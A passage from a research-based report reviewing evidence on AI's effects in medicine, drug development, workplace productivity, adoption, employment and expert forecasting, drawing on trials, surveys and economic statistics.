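The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then missed many of the correct suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than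 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with a real, terrible headache may describe it better. The models were also old by the time the study appeared. Even so, a model can only use what people tell it, and a clinician would have asked about the details they left out.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AI system AMIE interviewed 100 patients in Boston by text before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know which work was AMIE's rated its lists about as good as the doctors', but they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because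 they had seen AMIE's summary beforehand and could examine the patient. The study also had no comparison group of patients without AMIE.

### Doctors who use one

Access to a good model has often helped doctors less than one might expect, even though they should be better than patients at judging its suggestions. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

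The way doctors use the model matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combined scores. AI may also help more with planning treatment than with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 percentage points, though physicians using it spent about two more minutes on each case.

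*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later updated) reports the most current of these trials. In it, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases drawn from questions that general practitioners had sent to specialists. They could use GPT-5.4 for some cases but not others. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4, but they still scored below the leading models working alone.

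On average, the physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, so collaboration should help.

The models were far from safe on their own, though. Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. The program that marked the plans penalized omissions strictly, so some of these errors may be steps a doctor would have taken for granted.

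A physician who accepts more of a model's advice will also accept more of its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who were not told beforehand that the model's answer would sometimes be wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on some false advice. Long use of AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' rate of finding growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so something else may have caused the drop.

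### A trial that counted sick patients

Most of these studies of language models scored answers about written cases, but researchers in Kenya followed real patients to see whether they got better. Penda Health, which runs clinics around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes how the tool led a clinical officer named Njeri to refer a baby with a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

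Devex reports that a study of nearly 40,000 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians used a generative AI tool for decision support. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers with AI as better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

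The trial therefore rules out a large short-term benefit in these clinics but not a small one. Most of the patients would have recovered anyway, and the clinics already checked their work carefully. A 14-day count would also mostly miss the benefit of finding a baby's heart defect that needs surgery months later. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The AI cost four cents per patient, so proving that it saves lives could cost far more than using it.

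### How Utah widens permission

In most of these trials, a clinician made the final decision. Utah has begun letting AI prescribe without one, in small steps. The state first allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first in the United States.

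Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions, with physician oversight reduced in stages, according to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

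By the rule used earlier for driverless cars, 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake would show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 that it is probably below 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it is far too weak for a blood thinner, for which one bad prescription in a thousand could be unacceptable. Supervisors will need many more cases before they can safely reduce oversight of riskier drugs.

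AI has also received only narrow permission to diagnose without a doctor. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug and device regulator, authorised a system that checks diabetic patients' eyes for damage on its own. In a trial with 900 people, it had caught 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The authorisation covered one disease in one group of patients. Permission will probably continue to come through a long series of such authorisations, each for a particular task, rather than for all of medicine at once.

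### From target to approved drug

Developing a drug takes much longer than testing software. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They search for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones, and test them in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a small number of people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

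Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the typical length and success rate of each stage in 2010:

| Stage | Years | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Choosing the most promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving them | 2.0 | 85% |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
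| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Application and approval | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages take 13.5 years in total, including 5.5 years before human trials. Multiplying the last four success rates gives a 12% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach patients. A later industry analysis, covering 2011 to 2020, put the chance at 7.9%.

AI mainly speeds up the early stages of drug development. It can suggest targets and design molecules, and the protein shapes AlphaFold predicts help chemists see where a molecule might bind. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 5 of them before human trials. If AI made the work before trials ten times faster, it would take half a year, but the remaining 7 years would not change. The whole process would take 7.5 years, which is only 1.6 times faster.

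### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known test of AI across the early stages of drug development. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used its software to identify the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to help design the molecule. The company says it went from target to phase 1 in less than 30 months.

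In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues gave 71 patients in China a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out. That amount rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

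This evidence is encouraging but weak. The difference between the drug and the placebo was about 119 millilitres, and combining the published margins of error gives a plausible range from roughly 11 millilitres in favour of the placebo to 250 in favour of the drug. Rentosertib had not entered phase 3 by the end of 2025. It needs a trial with many more patients and much longer treatment.

Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, using physical simulations and machine learning. In December 2025, its current owner, Takeda, announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that the company would seek approval. Whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on how much credit the simulations deserve. An approved drug already acted on the same target, so zasocitinib's success shows that computers can help design a good molecule,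 but not that they can find a new way to treat a disease.

Other candidates have failed, as conventional drugs often do. In May 2025, Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped REC-994, its drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Longer follow-up had not confirmed early signs of benefit.

### Fewer failures and shorter trials

Optimists reply that the 7.5-year calculation leaves out failed drug candidates, the largest source of waste in drug development. If AI produces better candidates, companies will get more approved drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial takes as long as before.

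In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues examined how AI-discovered drugs had performed in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with roughly half across the industry. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate. If both rates held and later success rates matched the industry's, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering phase 1 would reach patients, more than twice the industry's 7.9%.

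But with only 10 drugs in phase 2, the true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The pattern also makes sense if AI is better at chemistry than at biology. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, which careful design can improve. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target was wrong. AI may therefore be more valuable for finding better targets than for designing molecules. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked the target to the disease, and AI could help researchers find more such links.

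The other reply is that trials themselves can become shorter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. Statistics support part of this, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter. If half of patients recover without a drug, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to reliably detect a drug that raises recovery to 60%, but only about 90 in each group if the drug raises it to 70%.

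A smaller trial can recruit its patients faster, but they still need time to get better or worse. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020 and had American authorisation by December, largely because infections were so common that enough unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill to show that the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug meant to slow dementia takes longer because the disease progresses slowly. Even if a drug's effect is strong enough to show in a small trial, ruling out a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients.

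Regulators can shorten their reviews. In 2025 the FDA announced a scheme to review some priority drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. This saves less than a year, but it requires no scientific breakthrough. The biggest gains will probably come in diseases where an early blood test or scan reliably predicts whether a drug will help patients.

### Trials of outdated systems

AI changes faster than researchers can complete a trial. The first women joined the MASAI mammography trial in 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), but by the time the final results appeared, clinics had been able to use version 2.1 for more than a year.

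A newer version may not be better in every respect. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian screening examinations. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, those that appeared between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The upgrade mostly helped the program agree with what radiologists could already see. A trial of the new version might therefore find that it saves more work than the old one but does not further reduce interval cancers.

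Language models change faster still. The Kenyan clinics used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues advise treating their result as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians might not follow it. Experts reviewed cases in which the Kenyan tool had raised its most serious warnings. They judged more than 90% of the warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the cases. The physicians in Wu's trial had a much newer model and still left out much of its good advice.

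## Workplace trials, adoption records and economic statistics

Researchers can test AI much faster in an office than in a clinic, because a support worker usually settles a complaint within the hour, whereas a cancer may take years to return. Workplace trials therefore give the clearest figures for what AI adds to a job. But they cover few jobs, and economists have struggled to find the same gains in national statistics.

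### Customer support and programming

One of the first large studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), used records for 5,172 people who answer technical questions by text chat for a software company. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each conversation and suggested replies, which workers could ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with colleagues who did not yet have it. About 1,300 workers received it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. A staged rollout provides weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers may choose who goes first, but following the same workers before and after they get the assistant removes much of that problem.

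Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Beginners and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including data on which replies came from the company's best workers, so it mostly gave beginners knowledge that the experts already had. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

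Experienced programmers fared worse in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, taking 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers, who had worked for years on large open-source projects, listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the gap between the measured times and the developers' own estimates. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

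METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports changes in the time each task took. The last column below shows these changes as work done per hour, the measure used in the customer support study, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| Developers | Change in time per task | Change in work per hour |
|---|---|---|
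| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| Ten of the same, late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

METR calls the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks from the study. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

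Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment measures no benefit.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not tell by how much. The models in both trials are well behind those of late 2026, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical result. It is still a reason to be wary of surveys, because the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

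The customer support figure is outdated in a different way. It measures workers using an assistant, while newer systems can deal with many customers directly. A company that uses such a system will care less about how many problems each worker resolves and more about how many still reach a worker.

### Practice with a tutor and exams without one

In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school could still do mathematics after they lost access to AI. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use a plain version of GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked. A third group had a tutor version, which gave hints that teachers had prepared and avoided giving the answer.

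Pupils with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more. In a later exam, which everyone sat without AI, pupils who had practised with the plain version scored 17% worse than the group that had never had AI. Those who had practised with the tutor version scored about the same as that group.

The trial covered only four sessions, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes as a tutor. But it would also give away better answers, so the main finding may still largely hold. Judging either tool by pupils' homework would have badly misled a school.

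AI tutors can teach well when people design the lessons around them. In a trial that Gregory Kestin and colleagues published in 2025, 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class. For each topic, half the students used the tutor and half attended the class. Their median gain on a test immediately afterwards was more than twice as large with the tutor. The students were motivated and attended a selective university, and the trial lasted two weeks, so it is weak evidence of how well AI tutors would teach twelve-year-olds over a whole year.

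### What scientists report about their own work

Nobody has run a comparable trial on a whole research career, and the largest recent study observed scientists who had already chosen to use AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics who had signed up for a free plan for researchers. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, ran the study and employs or pays all three researchers.

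Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports a survey of 251 of them, who thought AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks. About 45% said the time spent checking and correcting its answers limited its value.

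METR's developers were also sure they had become faster. The scientists may have become faster, since they had better models and chose when to use them, but their estimates can't prove it. Software sorted the messages into categories, which protected privacy but prevented anyone from checking the sorting by hand.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a similar study by Google of its own users, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. This fits with the OpenAI survey if AI helps with only part of the job. For example, someone who does 14 hours' worth of work in 7 has doubled their speed at that work but freed only 14% of a 50-hour week.

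Codreanu and colleagues also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a biologist could think of ten experiments a month and run ten. If AI helps the biologist think of thirty, the laboratory can still run only ten. Those ten may be better chosen, but the pace of discovery now depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run.

### Why factories waited for electric motors

Factories could buy electric power from the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

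A steam-powered factory usually had one huge engine that turned a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to every machine. According to History News Network's account of David's argument, this arrangement determined the building's design. Owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, which was often not the best place for the work.

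The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. With separate motors, owners could build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest.

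This took decades partly because an owner with a sound building and a paid-for steam engine had little reason to tear them down for a somewhat better layout. Architects and managers also had to work out what the better layout was. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online digest of David's paper, electricity reached half of factory power about two decades after 1899, and the gain in productivity came in the early 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that the new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

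Electric motors are only one often-cited case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average.

This figure is an average over countries, many of them poor, and it measures the delay before a country takes up a technology, not the time until most people use it. People sometimes misread it as the time a new technology takes to spread through an economy like that of the United States. The averages also hide a strong trend toward faster arrival, from more than a century for steamships to roughly a decade for the internet.

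The predicted year also depends on the starting date, and AI has several possible ones. Adding 45 years to 1960, when an early form of today's artificial neuron became standard, gives 2005, while starting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gives 2067. The study is good evidence that delays were long and have shrunk, but it does little to support a prediction of any particular year.

### The case for slow change

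Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on histories like these. In his slides, Narayanan applies their four steps to one technology. Language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation, the last step, would mean something like software tailored to each person, which would require companies to rethink how they make and sell software.

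Better models speed up the first step and sometimes the second, but not the later ones. This is especially true where mistakes are dangerous and regulators expand permission only after seeing how a system behaves in use, as Utah does with AI prescriptions.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, also explains why adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If the same share had owned a personal computer at a similar stage, it would have indicated much heavier use, because few people would have spent thousands of dollars on a computer they rarely used.

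A longer historical view comes from Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, who thinks that bad forecasts often come from mixing up four speeds:

| Stage | How long Brooks expects it to take | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes far longer | First neuron models in 1943, breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
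| Hype | No figure given; it fades as new hype arrives | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses |
| Solid product to mass use | 20 years or more, even for software | Unix, begun in 1969, whose descendant Linux Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the world economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in the home, container shipping |

The distinction is useful because a new idea can go through the hype stage while its products barely work. The figures are less convincing. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and containers had reorganised world trade well before 2006. Unix was in regular commercial use long before Microsoft took an interest in Linux.

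When a reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that the reader was making the "this time is different mistake", as people had with every earlier technology he listed. But delays have shortened a great deal in Comin and Hobijn's data, which supports the reader. The 50 years seen in the past therefore does not look like a minimum for the future.

### The reply

Those who expect AI to change work faster than electricity changed factories point out that a law firm can start using a language model by opening an account. The firm's habits, contracts and job descriptions still have to change, which is difficult, but it doesn't need a new building.

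AI still requires new physical infrastructure. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, already a larger share than the telecom boom of the late 1990s reached. But a few very rich companies are making this investment for everyone else, so adoption no longer has to wait for thousands of factory owners to decide individually to rebuild.

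AI might also do some of the work of installing itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redraw a factory's floor plan, a language model can write the code that connects it to a company's old database. Programming offers the best evidence so far. According to METR, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes that programmers recorded on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, by February 2026, a year after its release. Hospitals and banks can't adopt AI as quickly, because programmers are unusually good at installing software and needed nobody's permission for many of those changes.

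oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attacks the reasoning instead. She accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair point of logic. An AI that handles 80% of a job may change an office slowly, and one that handles all of it may then change the same office quickly, because the firm no longer has to fit a person and a machine together. But past technologies are still the only ones whose spread anyone can measure, and the argument gives no reason to expect the jump in any particular year.

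### How many use AI, and how much

Survey estimates of AI use vary widely. A Federal Reserve (2026) note cites a review of 16 surveys and other estimates, which put the use of AI at work in mid-2024 at between 5% and 40%. By the end of 2025 the gap was wider. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports that 18% of American firms were using AI, while American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of businesses reported using it.

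Much of the difference can come from what researchers count. Suppose 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 500 each. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of workers. A survey that counts every firm equally gives the first figure, and one that reaches mostly large firms gives something closer to the second. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about.

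Adoption also varies by industry. The same Federal Reserve analysis found rates of about 30% in finance and 33% in professional services such as law and consulting, compared with 18% overall. In both industries, more than 60% of individual workers said they used generative AI. People in these fields mostly read, write and calculate, and someone else usually checks their work before a mistake does harm.

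*AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. The 32% figure is the better sign of change, because the 53% includes people who used AI only a few times. It is also high for products that barely existed four years earlier.

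Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms and concluded that AI adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. They attributed the gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If all of it came from American customers, it would equal about 0.3% of US GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), notes that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, but that most firms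 still use AI lightly or not at all.

The figures therefore support the faster view on first use and spending. Electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power almost two decades after they went on sale, whereas more than half of American employees had at least tried AI at work in under four years. The evidence on how firms operate still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's slower view, since most offices in 2026 have added AI to their existing way of working without reorganising around it.

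### Output and productivity

AI can raise GDP in two ways, which people often confuse. Building data centres adds to demand, as any construction does. Using AI may let people produce more per hour, and this is the effect that would transform their fields.

Furman's November 2026 estimates cover only the effects of building data centres. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American production. In the model, the boom raised GDP by about 0.3%. When he included the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

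A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a far more dramatic figure from Furman, who calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Both numbers can be right. The 92% came from adding up the parts of GDP that grew, and much of the equipment was imported. It also did not allow for what would have happened without the boom. Furman warned at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, which he guessed could have offset about half of the lost growth.

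In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯 (2026) sees signs "if you squint" that using AI has raised productivity, but they are debatable and not large. He cites his earlier estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, about 14% altogether, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of that growth.

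Even that may be generous, because output per hour can also rise when people work harder or have more machines. Economists remove these effects to estimate total factor productivity, the growth that more labour and equipment can't explain. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity, corrected for how hard firms were using their workers and machines, grew by 0.07%. A single year's figure is noisy and statisticians often revise it, but this one doesn't support claims of an AI productivity boom. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view because most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread.

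National productivity can rise only slightly even when some firms gain a lot from AI. Furman sorts firms into three groups. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. Most have hardly started. Others have become less productive for now, because they pay staff to experiment with AI and have nothing to sell from it yet. If the successful tenth produced 15% more per hour, like the customer support workers, and nothing changed elsewhere, national productivity would rise by 1.5%. That is half a percentage point a year over three years, before subtracting the losses of firms still experimenting.

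Economists call this path a J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. The idea fits the history of electric motors, but early costs without gains are weak evidence for it, since a technology that never raises productivity begins the same way. If AI is following a J-curve, firms that started early should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not. Furman's successful tenth suggests that some are, though the figure is his rough estimate.

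*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 judgement that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. He multiplied these figures to get a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

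The second number came partly from the first version of the customer support study. Both inputs therefore describe models from before 2024, used as assistants on a limited set of tasks. If AI handled 20% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same calculation would give 6%. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer support study, told Wells that AI was creating the potential for "massive productivity gains". The two economists disagree mainly about how much of the economy will come to resemble the trials, and less about what the trials found.

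### Missing jobs

The effects of AI may show up in employment before productivity, because a firm can stop hiring in a month. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job markets, and the group RAISE US. The researchers projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019. The projection is about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs.

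The researchers say that firms are not hiring these people, rather than laying them off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. Beginners do much of the routine work that AI does well, so one would expect to see an effect on them first.

The 1.5 million gap depends heavily on the trend line. It disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 for reasons other than AI. The researchers name two such reasons. Interest rates rose, and companies that had hired far too many people during the pandemic stopped replacing those who left. The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT launched,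 when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it.

Recent graduates offer a better test, because they compete for the jobs that AI is supposed to be removing. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared their unemployment in the United States from June to August 2026 with that of older graduates and of young people without a degree, since a general slowdown would hurt those groups too. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

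This rules out the sudden wave of jobless graduates that several prominent executives had predicted for the summer. The Burning Glass account could still be right, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and takes a job in a shop is not counted in white-collar employment but is not unemployed either. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change to come later.

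Employers have also overestimated how quickly AI would cut jobs. Rike and Buchanan compare two surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

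## Expert surveys and forecasting contests, scored against events

Employers expected AI to cut jobs sooner than it did, while people forecasting AI's capabilities have more often expected advances to come later than they did. Several groups now collect capability forecasts with dates and conditions that anyone can check later, so both the correct and the incorrect ones stay on record.

### How wording moves a date by decades

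The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest round, from October 2023. The researchers wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered each $50, and got 2,778 responses, or 15%.

Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be possible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

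The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. If respondents had firm views, both question wordings would produce about the same date. The published median of 2047 combines the two groups.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date much further, to 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close. Both questions told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so adoption shouldn't explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants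 and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs probably made them more cautious than thinking about tasks would have.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the two questions and got a median of 2073. He also found that people quote the 2047 date far more often than the 2116 one. The spread of opinion is more informative than any of these dates. In his analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

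The forecast dates also shift between surveys. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues in 2019 resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and found that their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the median moved 13 years earlier. Such surveys are weak evidence of when anything will happen, though they are good evidence of what the profession thinks at the time.

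### Researchers' dates that events have overtaken

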